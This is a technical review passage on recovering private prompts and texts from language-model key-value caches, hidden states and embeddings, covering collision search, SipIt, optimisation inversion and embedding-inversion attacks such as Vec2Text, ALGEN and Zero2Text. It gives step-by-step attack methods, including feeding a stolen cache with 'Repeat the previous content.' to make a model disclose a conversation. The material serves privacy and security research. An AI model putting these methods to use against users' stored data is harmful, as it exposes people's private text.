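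Lookup fails when different candidates produce the same observed output. In the example, an attacker who saw only the first output entry couldn't tell (3, 1, 1) from (1, 2, 3), since both give 4. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes this problem in an attack that observes only which parts of a layer are active. Several tokens can produce the same pattern, so the attack uses the language model's next-token predictions to choose between them.

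Yi and colleagues point out that a first-layer value depends only on the token and the public weights, so an attacker can compute one table in advance that covers every prompt. They used such a table after breaking KV-Cloak, the defence that Luo, Shao and colleagues proposed. In tests on 3,000 real prompts, with models of up to 32 billion parameters running on graphics processors, the attack identified all the tokens in each block of the cache, but not their order.

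This kind of table doesn't work for every design. GPT-2, for example, adds a position vector to the embedding before the first layer, so the attacker would have to compute a separate set of outputs for each position.

### Searching one token at a time

From the second layer on, a token's key and value also depend on the tokens before it. A complete table would therefore need an entry for every possible text, or about 10¹⁰² entries for prompts of 20 tokens.

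The collision attack in *Shadow in the Cache* reconstructs the prompt from left to right. Later tokens can't affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so the attacker can identify the first token without knowing the rest. They then run their own copy of the model on that token followed by each candidate for the second, and compare the resulting keys and values with those in the stolen cache. When a candidate matches, they add it to the prompt and move on to the next token. For a 20-token prompt, this takes at most about 2.6 million tests. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) uses the same kind of search on hidden states.

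The attack needs the cache of only one layer, and it can work whatever the layer's depth or the shape of its matrices. To save time, it tests candidate tokens in batches of 256, starting with those to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. On Llama 3.2 1B, reconstructing a prompt took 5.06 seconds on average. Searching only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary reduced this to 2.17 seconds and kept about 96% of the accuracy.

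#### Deciding what counts as a match

Stopping early saves time, but the attacker needs a rule for recognising the correct token without testing all the others. Luo, Shao and colleagues found that the distances for wrong candidates roughly follow a bell curve. Their basic attack accepts a candidate if its distance is more than three standard deviations below the average for its batch.

A wrong candidate passes this test about 0.13% of the time. That sounds negligible, but the attacker may test many wrong candidates before reaching the right one. If the correct token is r-th on the list, the chance of success is

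P(a wrong candidate fails the test)ʳ⁻¹ × P(the correct candidate passes)

An attacker would correctly identify a token ranked 64th about 92% of the time. If a prompt had 20 such tokens, the attacker would get all of them right only 18% of the time. Most tokens are easier to predict, but a mistake on one token can also spoil the comparisons that follow it.

A stricter test can reject the correct token, so it isn't always better. On the first layer of the 1B model, a threshold of two standard deviations gave a score of 0.36, three gave 0.71 and four gave 0.66. The strictest threshold also took more than four times as long as the threshold of three.

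An enhanced version of the attack uses caches from known texts to measure how far correct and incorrect candidates usually are from the target, then sets the threshold from those distances. With the right weights, the two sets of distances differ enough for the attacker to choose a threshold that almost never misclassifies a candidate. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for both versions.

| Model under attack | Basic search: first, middle, last layer | Enhanced search: first, middle, last layer |
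|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.50, 0.56, 0.44 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.71, 0.62, 0.68 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.73, 0.46, 0.62 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83, 0.44, 0.56 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.84, 0.36, 0.58 | 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, using the weights of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63, 0.23, 0.41 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.48 |

When the attacker had the exact weights, the enhanced search recovered nearly all of the text from every layer tested, including on the two Llama models where inversion had scored zero. The basic search therefore did worse because of its stopping rule, not because the cache lacked information. On LLaMA 7B, for example, the basic search scored only 0.50 on the same first-layer cache from which inversion recovered the whole text.

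Inversion, by contrast, worked only on the first layer. On LLaMA 7B, its score fell from 1.00 on the first layer to 0.04 on the middle layer. The key matrix there is still square, so the attacker may be able to recover the layer's input, but that input is no longer the embedding of a single token. Comparing it with the vocabulary's embeddings therefore gives the wrong words.

#### Attacking a fine-tuned model with the original weights

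The last row of the table shows results for an attacker who doesn't have the exact weights. The attacker used the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to target DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fine-tuned version of that model. With these weights, even the correct token produces keys and values slightly different from those in the cache, so the gap between right and wrong candidates narrows.

The enhanced attack still scored 0.87 on the first layer, but on the middle layer it scored only 0.12, worse than the basic attack's 0.23. Its threshold was set on the assumption that the correct token would usually be about eighth on the list. The correct token's average rank was about 4 in the first layer but seemed to be above 128 in the middle layer. When the correct token is that far down the list, the threshold lets through too many false matches.

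Early mistakes probably explain much of the difference in rank. The model ranks candidates using the text the attacker has reconstructed so far, so wrong words lead to poor predictions. In the first layer, the correct token still produces a good match after a mistake, because its key and value don't depend on the preceding words. In deeper layers, a wrong word changes the keys and values the attacker computes for every later candidate.

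These results cover one fine-tuned model, and a model that differed more from its public version would presumably be harder to attack. Still, they show that keeping the fine-tuned weights secret may not protect the cache, even though the attacker can't reproduce its contents exactly.

#### Search tolerates noise better than inversion

Luo, Shao and colleagues also tested the attacks after adding random noise to the cache. On the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, one noise setting reduced the inversion score from 0.99 to 0.62, but the enhanced search still scored 0.97. The search compares outputs directly, so it doesn't magnify the noise, and the correct token only has to stand out from the others.

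Noise protected the first layer of LLaMA 7B much more than the middle or last. Under a similar setting, the enhanced search scored 0.10 on the first layer, 0.90 on the middle one and 0.98 on the last. This may be because the later keys and values are larger, so the same amount of noise hides less of them. An attacker who can choose a layer therefore won't necessarily do best with the first, even though inversion succeeds only there.

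### Asking the model to repeat the prompt

An attacker who has the cache of all the layers can also try to recover the text without any matching. Luo, Shao and colleagues loaded a stolen cache into a model and added the instruction "Repeat the previous content." The model continued as if the private conversation had just been its input.

This *injection attack* takes only one pass through the model, but it is less accurate. The average ROUGE-L score was 0.42, ranging from 0.29 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 0.69 for LLaMA 7B. Its output can still convey the prompt's meaning when the wording is wrong. Luo, Shao and colleagues suggest that LLaMA 7B did best because it has separate keys and values for every head, which preserve more context. That is plausible, but it was the only such model tested, and its training also differed from that of the others.

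### Models that replace part of the cache

Some newer models don't keep a separate key and value for each token in every layer. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Super replace part of the cache with a recurrent state. This is a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates after every token, and it can gradually lose older information.

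An attacker who sees only the final state can't search token by token in the same way, because there is no stored result after each token to check a guess against. They could test a guess for the whole prompt, but there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. The remaining attention layers still keep an ordinary cache, so an attacker with the weights could in principle run the search on one of those.

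Even the recurrent state can reveal private facts. Fu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict such facts from a small, noisy selection of the state's numbers. The classifiers could infer details a user had provided and instructions the model had to follow, including after the conversation had moved on to public topics. They also predicted personal attributes of people whose texts weren't in the training data.

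## Can a prompt be recovered from a language model's deeper hidden states?

The search attacks on key-value caches also work on hidden states, provided that no two prompts produce the same ones. That isn't obviously true, because a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries however long the prompt is, and several of the steps that produce it discard information.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different prompts have different hidden states at the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole prompt. This holds in exact arithmetic for all prompts up to the model's maximum length, provided the model starts with random weights and trains by gradient descent for a finite number of steps.

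### Why different prompts get different states

Imagine a model with two tokens, 1 and 2, and a single weight w. For a two-token prompt (s₁, s₂), its last state is h = ws₁ + s₂. With two inputs and one output, this linear layer can't be injective on all real inputs. But there are only four prompts:

| Prompt | Last state | Last state if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | w + 1 | 1.5 |
| (1, 2) | w + 2 | 2.5 |
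| (2, 1) | 2w + 1 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 2w + 2 | 3 |

Two of these states are equal only if w is −1, 0 or 1. A weight drawn from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly one of those numbers, so the single number h almost always identifies both tokens.

The proof for real models follows the same idea:

1. Take two different prompts, and let D be the squared distance between their last states, as a function of all the model's weights. D is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. This is because matrix multiplication, softmax, normalisation and smooth activations such as GELU are all analytic, and so is any chain of them.
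2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane.
3. D is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, the model can pass the last token's embedding and position straight through. If they first differ earlier, one attention head can copy the differing token to the last position.
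4. The weights that make these two prompts collide therefore have no volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make any pair collide have no volume either, and random initial weights have zero probability of being among them.
5. Except on a set with no volume, a gradient step stretches and bends the space of weights without flattening it. It therefore can't move a positive share of the possible starting weights into the collision set, and neither can any finite number of steps.

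Individual components can still lose information. For example, LayerNorm gives (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) the same output, but this causes a collision only if two prompts produce such a pair. The prompts produce finitely many vectors, and with random weights, the probability that any two of them form such a pair is zero.

Someone who sets the weights by hand can still create collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also doesn't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero and so isn't analytic. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the last state at every layer, but notes that the argument doesn't cover common training practices such as clipping gradients and updating weights in low precision. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from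 hidden states to next-token probabilities.

### Searching for collisions

To check the theorem on trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They compared the last states of all 5 billion pairs and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts.

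| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 14B, 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distances grow with depth, but so do the lengths of the hidden states. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length, they stayed roughly constant across layers, so the growth doesn't mean that deeper layers separate prompts better.

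Randomly chosen texts are unlikely to have similar states, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a harder test. They took the ten prompts with the closest last states and added each token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time. For Gemma 3 1B, they compared about 343 billion pairs of the resulting states and again found no collisions.

Neither test focuses on long prompts that differ in a single early token, which might be the hardest to tell apart. Von Strauss measured the distance between the last states of random prompt pairs, divided it by the number of positions where the prompts differ, and found that this ratio shrinks as prompts get longer. But random prompts differ at almost every position, so the ratio would shrink with length even if the distances stayed the same. The result is therefore little evidence about single-token changes.

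### Distinct states can be very close

The theorem guarantees only that the distance between two states is greater than zero. If w = 1.001 in the toy model, the prompts (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the states 3.001 and 3.002, which are distinct but both round to 3.00 at two decimal places.

The error a set of states can tolerate depends on m, the smallest distance between any two of them. Von Strauss shows that changing every state by less than m/2 can't make two of them coincide. Changes of m/2 or more can make the two closest states meet at their midpoint.

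Rounding is one such change. Von Strauss ran language models on film reviews and web text, then rounded the last states. No prompts collided at 8 bits per entry, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

This rounding was crude. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and the experiment spaced them evenly over a range set by the largest entry in the layer. A few hidden-state entries are usually far larger than the rest, so most of the smaller ones probably rounded to zero. A 4-bit format with a separate scale for each entry would presumably cause fewer collisions.

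Rounding a model's weights is different from rounding its hidden states. It produces a slightly different model, which still computes its hidden states with many more digits than the rounded weights have. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in five models with 4-bit weights.

### Some long prompts must collide

On a real computer, no model can give every long prompt its own last state, because there are more possible prompts than states. A 16-bit number has at most 2¹⁶ values, so a state made of 4,096 such numbers has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 contributes just under 17 bits, so there are about 2⁶⁵⁵⁵⁰ possible sequences of 3,863 tokens. From that length on, some prompts must share a state. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes real numbers with unlimited digits.

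The limit matters less for natural text, because almost all possible token sequences are gibberish. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per character. At about 3.94 characters per token, that is around 4 bits per token instead of 17, which raises the limit to roughly 16,600 tokens.

Even beyond that length, two prompts that people write are very unlikely to share a state. A billion people who each wrote a thousand prompts a day for a century would produce about 2¹¹⁰ pairs of prompts, far fewer than the 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. But an attacker doesn't have a list of the prompts people have written. If several plausible texts share a state, the attacker can't tell which one the user typed.

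The limit also applies only to a single state. An attacker who has the states at every position gets another 65,536 bits for each token, far more than the 17 needed to specify it.

Finite precision can also undermine other results that assume exact arithmetic. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) shows that transformers on real computers lose some of their theoretical abilities on long inputs, because repeatedly adding the same number can stop changing the total. In bfloat16, for example, a total built by adding 1 repeatedly stops at 256, because 257 rounds to 256. Software often adds in 32-bit precision instead, where this happens only at about 16.8 million.

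### SipIt recovers prompts exactly, but needs every position

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at one layer. It works like the search attack on caches, but saves time by using gradients to decide which tokens to test first.

SipIt can tolerate some noise. Suppose the attacker has already recovered the start of the prompt, and let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidates for the next token would produce. If the error in the observed state is smaller than Δ/2, the correct token's state is still the closest match.

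In the toy model with w = 0.5, an attacker who knows that the first token is 2 must choose between the states 2 and 3, and can tolerate an error of up to 0.5. An attacker who knows only the last state must choose among 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and can tolerate only half as much error. The difference is far greater for real prompts, because the number of possibilities multiplies with every unknown token.

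In tests on GPT-2 small, SipIt recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, including some made of random tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with about 65 minutes when the search tested tokens in random order. An earlier gradient-based method, HardPrompts, recovered none.

SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights. On Llama, it tested only about 270 of the 128,256 candidates per token. An attacker who runs the same 4-bit model can reproduce the states without any error, so these recoveries are not good evidence that SipIt tolerates noise, although Nikolaou and colleagues present them that way. Recovering the prompts by searching with the original weights would be good evidence.

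All these results use the hidden states at every position in the prompt. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but SipIt can't recover the prompt from that state, and trying every possible prompt would be infeasible. Nikolaou and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

The method needs one vector for each token, but services that return embeddings from GPT-type models normally return one vector for a whole text. Słowikowski and Majewski overlook this difference in a later paper, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, when they write that their similar method applies directly to such services.

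Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's exact words, and should have the same legal duties as someone who holds the prompt. This argument is strong for a server that receives the states at all positions, but weaker for a database that keeps only the last state of each document.

### Optimising the whole prompt at once

Other attacks also use the states at every position but recover the input by optimisation. They start with arbitrary input embeddings, run them through the model's early layers and adjust them until the resulting states match the observed ones. They then replace each embedding with the nearest token.

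This becomes difficult in deep layers. Dong and colleagues found that the gradients guiding the adjustments reached about 10¹² at the eighth layer of Llama 2, which made the process unstable. They solved this by writing each unknown embedding as a weighted sum of 4,096 fixed vectors and adjusting the weights within limits. This kept the gradients about as small as in shallow layers.

The table shows how well both versions recovered 479 short instructions from Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers. Token F1 again measures token overlap, out of 100.

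| Layer | Version | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Direct | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Weighted sum | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | Weighted sum | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Weighted sum | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Weighted sum | 4.0% | 56.0 |

The attack's reconstruction shared more tokens with the original prompt at layer 24 than at layer 16. The model computes the states at layer 24 from those at layer 16, so the layer 24 states can't contain more information about the prompt. The lower score at layer 16 must therefore come from the optimisation, and the decline in deeper layers is at least partly a weakness of the attack. Dong and colleagues noticed that the optimisation stopped improving earlier at layer 16 but don't know why.

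The main advantage of this approach is that it handles long prompts. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical question from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct with an F1 of 86.88. Hundreds of tokens were still wrong, but most of the text was readable. SipIt took about 55 seconds per token on the 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, so at that speed it would need more than two and a half days to recover a prompt of the same length.

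With the best settings, the attack achieved an average F1 of about 97 or 98 on the longest prompts from two medical datasets, though it recovered none of them perfectly. Many of the mistakes were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", because such words have similar embeddings. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the attack recovered 64% of the long prompts in one coding dataset exactly, and 50% in another. Dong and colleagues suspect that Qwen is easier to attack because its attention layers include bias terms, unlike Llama's, but they haven't tested this.

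In an earlier attack, *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared deep hidden states directly with the vocabulary's embeddings, which gave an F1 of only 26 at layer 30 of Llama 2 7B. Training a version of GPT-2 to convert the hidden states back into input embeddings before the comparison raised the F1 to 66. The same method raised it to 75 at the last layer of ChatGLM-6B.

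#### How much do gradients contribute?

Słowikowski and Majewski studied a method that recovers a prompt one token at a time from GPT-2 small's last-layer hidden states. It optimises a trial embedding, then runs the tokens nearest to it through the model until one reproduces the observed state. With up to 2,000 candidates, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps, it recovered 97.5%.

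Those 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so much of the final accuracy probably comes from lookup. On the same 100 prompts, SipIt was more accurate (100% compared with 96%) and about 47 times faster, because it tests a real token after every optimisation step.

The slower method does let the attacker check the recovered prompt and see where it is wrong without knowing the original text. When every token is correct, the recovered prompt reproduces the observed states almost perfectly. After a wrong token, the mismatch jumps and then grows at later positions, and by the end of the prompt it is about ten billion times larger.

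Most errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that names, numbers and technical terms are easier to recover, because their embeddings are further from those of other tokens. This is plausible, but common tokens would dominate a list of errors even if every token were equally hard to recover. Error rates for each kind of token would be better evidence.

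### How much does the last state reveal on its own?

Attackers who have only the last state can train a decoder to guess the text from it, but this is much less successful. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) did this for a Llama model with about a billion parameters, using varied text from the web. The decoder got 34.8% of tokens right in 16-token texts, 11.2% at 64 tokens and 5.3% at 512.

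Badger uses these results to argue against calling language models invertible without qualification. Their components aren't one-to-one on arbitrary vectors. On a finite set of texts, almost any model gives each text a different output, but this is little evidence that anyone can recover a text from its output. Badger instead proposes calling a model invertible only if someone can find an inverse with a reasonable amount of computation, set at about 24 hours on one high-end H100 processor.

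The two positions are compatible, because the theorem concerns whether the last state identifies the text and Badger's experiments concern how easily a decoder can extract the text from that state. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a better decoder might find more.

Still, the scores probably depend on the models as well as the decoders. When Badger trained a small transformer to reproduce its input instead of predicting the next token, a decoder recovered 33.5% of the tokens in 512-token texts from a single vector. For a transformer of the same size trained on next-token prediction, the figure was 5.0%, barely above the 4.7% for an untrained one. Predicting the next token usually requires only a few details from the text, so training does little to make the model keep the rest in a form that is easy to decode.

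*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) got better results on short texts. The researchers trained a small network to convert a last-token state into inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, which then generated a guess at the original text. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the word-overlap score was between 0.46 and 0.64 out of 1, depending on which model the state came from. This score counts matching words even if they are in the wrong place, while Badger's does not, so the results aren't directly comparable. The researchers also chose the layer that worked best for each model, which was often near the middle.

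Even when the wording was wrong, the guesses usually had the right subject. Another language model rated how well they matched the original prompt's topic, giving average scores of 0.86 to 0.92 out of 1. The guesses were less accurate on names and other specific entities. Gemma 7B had the highest word overlap of the four models but the lowest entity score, 0.64 compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for the others, so recovering more words doesn't necessarily reveal more about people.

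Some attackers need only the general meaning of a prompt. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on Llama 3.2 1B that tries to recover this meaning, rather than the exact words, from an estimate of a single hidden state. Because anyone can download the model, the attackers could run it on their own texts and collect 2.68 million pairs of prompts and hidden states to train their decoder.

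## What if the attacker does not know the weights?

An attacker who steals a vector database may get thousands of embeddings but not the encoder, the model that computed them. Without the encoder's weights, the attacker has no matrix to invert, but can still learn a linear map from examples. This map usually leads into the embedding space of another model whose embeddings the attacker can already turn into text or images.

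### From faces to text

Researchers first used learned linear maps of this kind against face recognition. A recognition system stores a template for each enrolled person, and some systems report a match score that measures how far a submitted face is from the template. *Privacy & Security Issues Related to Match Scores* (Mohanty, 2006) approximated such a system by an affine transformation, which is a linear layer with a bias. The attacker submits each face in a set once against the target's account and records the scores.

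If the scores are distances, they determine the target's coordinates. Suppose three of the submitted faces have coordinates (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), and their squared distances from the target t are 10, 2 and 10. Subtracting the second squared distance from the first gives 8t₁ − 16 = 8, so t₁ = 3. Subtracting the third from the first gives 4t₂ − 4 = 0, so t₂ = 1. *Reconstruction of biometric image templates using match scores* (Mohanty, Sarkar and Kasturi, 2012), a patent on the method, then applies a pseudoinverse of the affine transformation to the coordinates to get an image of the face.

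In the 2006 test on a commercial system with 100 enrolled people, an attacker had a 93% chance of breaking in within 450 attempts. Phillips, Mohanty and colleagues found in *Subspace Approximation of Face Recognition Algorithms* that linear models approximate a surprisingly diverse set of face recognition methods well.

Vec2Text, the best-known attack on text embeddings, instead trains language models on millions of texts paired with their embeddings. John Morris and three other researchers introduced it in 2023. One model makes a first guess at the text from the target embedding. A second model improves the guess by using both the guess's embedding and the target embedding. The attacker runs the new guess through the encoder and repeats the correction. According to Elaasar and Lopes, the strongest version recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

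Elaasar and Lopes retrained Vec2Text for newer encoders on about 8.8 million web passages. Retraining for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. The attack exactly recovered 24.5% of general instructions of 60 to 80 characters from that encoder, 18.5% from Mistral's mistral-embed and 11.1% from GTR-base. Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and only five rounds of correction, so these lower rates don't show that newer encoders are safer.

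The three encoders ranked in the same order on all five kinds of text tested, which is also the order of their embedding sizes (1,536, 1,024 and 768 entries). Longer embeddings may preserve more detail, but the encoders differ in many other ways, so three are too few to show whether embedding size explains the ranking.

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) uses a diffusion model to reconstruct text from an embedding, instead of generating it one token at a time.

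### Fitting a map to known pairs

Suppose the attacker knows b texts and their d-dimensional embeddings from the victim's encoder. The attacker runs the same texts through their own encoder and looks for a matrix M such that Mv ≈ a for each text, where v is the victim's embedding and a is the attacker's.

Let E be the matrix whose rows are the known victim embeddings, and let A be the matrix whose rows are the attacker's embeddings of the same texts. The attacker wants EMᵀ to be as close as possible to A. Each row of M produces one entry of the attacker's embedding, so they can find the rows separately. If r is one row of M, written as a column, and c is the matching column of A, they need to solve

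Er ≈ c

This is the same problem as recovering the input of a linear layer. The known embeddings take the place of the weights, and the unknown row of M takes the place of the input. The pseudoinverse therefore gives r = E⁺c for each row, or for the whole map

Mᵀ = E⁺A

If E has full column rank, E⁺ is the left inverse of E, and the map is

Mᵀ = (EᵀE)⁻¹EᵀA

*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) gives this formula for its attack. EᵀE is a d × d matrix of rank at most b, so with fewer pairs than embedding dimensions it has no inverse and the formula is undefined. ALGEN's victim encoders produce embeddings of 768 to 3,072 entries, so the formula can't explain its results with one pair or with 30. The formula is also undefined at 1,000 pairs for the two OpenAI encoders, whose embeddings have 1,536 and 3,072 entries.

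The pseudoinverse E⁺ still exists in these cases. Many maps fit the known pairs perfectly, and E⁺ gives the map M with the shortest rows. Each row of M is a linear combination of the known victim embeddings, so M maps any direction perpendicular to all of them to zero.

For example, suppose the true map between the two spaces is the running example, [1 0 1; 0 1 1]. The attacker knows that (1, 0, 0) maps to (1, 0) and that (0, 1, 0) maps to (0, 1). The pseudoinverse gives M = [1 0 0; 0 1 0], which fits both pairs exactly but discards the third entry of every embedding, so it maps (3, 1, 1) to (3, 1) instead of (4, 2). If the attacker also knew that (0, 0, 1) maps to (1, 1), the pseudoinverse would give the correct map.

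Chen and colleagues observed such misleading fits. Their map reproduced the known embeddings perfectly with up to 100 pairs. As they added more pairs, the fit worsened until it was about as good as the fit on new texts.

### ALGEN

ALGEN's attacker first builds a decoder for their own embeddings. Chen and colleagues used the encoder of FLAN-T5-small, an open language model, which gives embeddings of 512 entries. They trained its decoder on 150,000 public web texts to reconstruct a text from its embedding, which took three hours on one graphics processor. The attacker then computes M from the known pairs, applies it to each stolen embedding and passes the result to the decoder. The decoder works for any victim encoder, and the attack makes no further queries once the attacker has the pairs. (Xiao wrongly lists ALGEN among the methods that repeatedly run guesses through the victim's encoder.)

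The table gives ROUGE-L scores, out of 100, for maps learned from 1,000 pairs. The decoder was trained on similar web texts, but not on the search passages.

| Victim encoder | Embedding entries | Web texts | Search passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 768 | 45.75 | 21.76 |
| GTR | 768 | 38.27 | 15.27 |
| mT5 | 768 | 43.35 | 19.33 |
| Multilingual BERT | 768 | 39.90 | 17.16 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 1,536 | 41.45 | 19.07 |
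| OpenAI 3-large | 3,072 | 41.31 | not reported |

On the web texts, the decoder scored only 54.16 even when given the attacker's own embeddings, so the linear map lowers the score fairly little compared with the decoder. Vec2Text, trained on the same 1,000 pairs, scored at most 17.38. Performance rose sharply up to 1,000 pairs and changed little between 2,000 and 8,000.

Scores on search passages are much lower, especially for phrases. For ada-002, a measure that also counts matching two-word sequences fell from 28.67 on web texts to 4.63 on search passages. Part of the decoder's success on web texts therefore probably comes from its familiarity with that kind of writing.

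#### What can 30 pairs or fewer reveal?

Chen and colleagues report a score of about 10 with a single pair and call this a partially successful attack. The algebra suggests otherwise. With one pair (v, a), the map is

M = avᵀ / ‖v‖²

This maps any other embedding u to (vᵀu / ‖v‖²)a. All the stolen embeddings end up on the same line, so the decoder receives only one number about each private text. If the attacker rescales the results to length 1, as is common with embeddings, only the sign of that number remains.

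A decoder can score 10 without any information about the private text, because ordinary sentences share common words. Chen and colleagues compare this score with 7.09 for random embeddings, but that baseline is weak because random vectors may not resemble any embedding the decoder was trained on. On another of their datasets, random embeddings scored 12.42. A fairer baseline would give the decoder the same realistic embedding every time.

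With 30 pairs, the score rises above 20. The decoder receives up to 30 independent numbers about each text, and the improvement over one pair suggests that they contain real information, such as the topic or the type of web page, but this falls far short of recovering the text. If embeddings had no preferred directions, a map from 30 pairs would use only about 4% of the squared length of a 768-entry embedding and 1% of a 3,072-entry one. Real embeddings have preferred directions, so the true share may be much higher.

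Word overlap can also make a reconstruction look more accurate than it is. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN reproduced a standard notice about TripAdvisor reviews almost perfectly, but it turned an advertisement for flights from Hermosillo into one for flights from Las Vegas, with most of the other words right. Across the test texts, the reconstructions scored only 20 to 24 out of 100 on names, dates and numbers.

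In other cases, word overlap understates the leak. An attacker with an English decoder reconstructed a French definition of an organic compound containing only carbon as "a chemical compound composed of carbon". The two texts share almost no words, but the attacker learned most of the meaning.

### Image embeddings

*Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same least-squares map to image embeddings from Gemini, Cohere, Nomic and CLIP models. Its attack, SLImE, describes a photograph instead of reconstructing its pixels. SLImE maps the stolen embedding into the attacker's space and searches there for matching tags, such as an object and its colour or two objects and how they relate. A language model then writes a caption from the ten best tags. A diffusion model can also generate a rough image from the mapped embedding, and another model then looks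 for objects in that image.

The attack rarely found the exact tags, and its retrieval score stayed below 0.25 out of 1 even with 10,000 pairs. The score rose to about 0.8 when Chen and colleagues also counted closely related tags as correct, but that score measured agreement with the tags that the attacker's own embedding of the photograph would have produced. Agreement with the tags from human captions was much lower. The rough images alone were enough to identify nearly half the objects.

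With 10,000 pairs, the captions scored nearly 50 on ROUGE-L against captions that a language model had written from the correct tags. The scores against human captions were between 10 and 30.

Chen and colleagues also report a score above 20 with just one pair and conclude that a single leaked example makes image embeddings vulnerable. But here too, a map from one pair places every photograph on the same line. The search compares directions, so it should return the same tags for every photograph whose embedding is positively correlated with the known one. If so, that score mostly reflects wording that captions share. The main results do not compare the method with a fixed or random embedding, so it is hard to tell how much of the higher scores comes from the photograph.

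### Learning the map while querying the encoder

A map learned from pairs of texts and embeddings can work poorly if those texts differ in kind from the ones the attacker wants to recover. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning a new map for each stolen embedding. It assumes that the attacker can submit texts to the victim's encoder and see their embeddings.

The attack builds the text one token at a time:

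1. A small language model proposes up to 1,000 possible next tokens for each partial text.
2. The attacker computes embeddings of the resulting texts with their own encoder and maps them into the victim's space.
3. They submit the most promising texts to the victim's encoder, which gives them new pairs.
4. They update the map with these pairs and rescore all the candidates. The score combines how plausible the language model finds the text with how close its mapped embedding is to the stolen one.
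5. They keep the ten best partial texts and continue.

The map goes from the attacker's embedding space to the victim's, the opposite direction from ALGEN's. The attacker compares candidates with the stolen embedding instead of decoding it. They fit the map with ridge regularisation (λ = 0.1), which works however few pairs they have.

The table compares three attacks on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Kim and colleagues gave ALGEN and Vec2Text 1,000 pairs from general web text and tested all three attacks on web-search passages and medical articles. BLEU-2 measures matching words and two-word sequences. Both scores are out of 100.

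| Attack | Search passages: ROUGE-L, BLEU-2 | Medical articles: ROUGE-L, BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | 8.33, 2.83 | 8.46, 2.49 |
| ALGEN | 13.69, 1.87 | 14.19, 1.87 |
| Zero2Text | 25.55, 17.14 | 25.64, 17.97 |

Zero2Text's map was also more accurate than ALGEN's. When Kim and colleagues used it to map the correct medical text into the victim's space, the result had a cosine similarity of 0.61 with the stolen embedding, compared with 0.32 for ALGEN's alignment. This makes sense because Zero2Text's map only has to work near one text, and many of its pairs come from texts that increasingly resemble that text.

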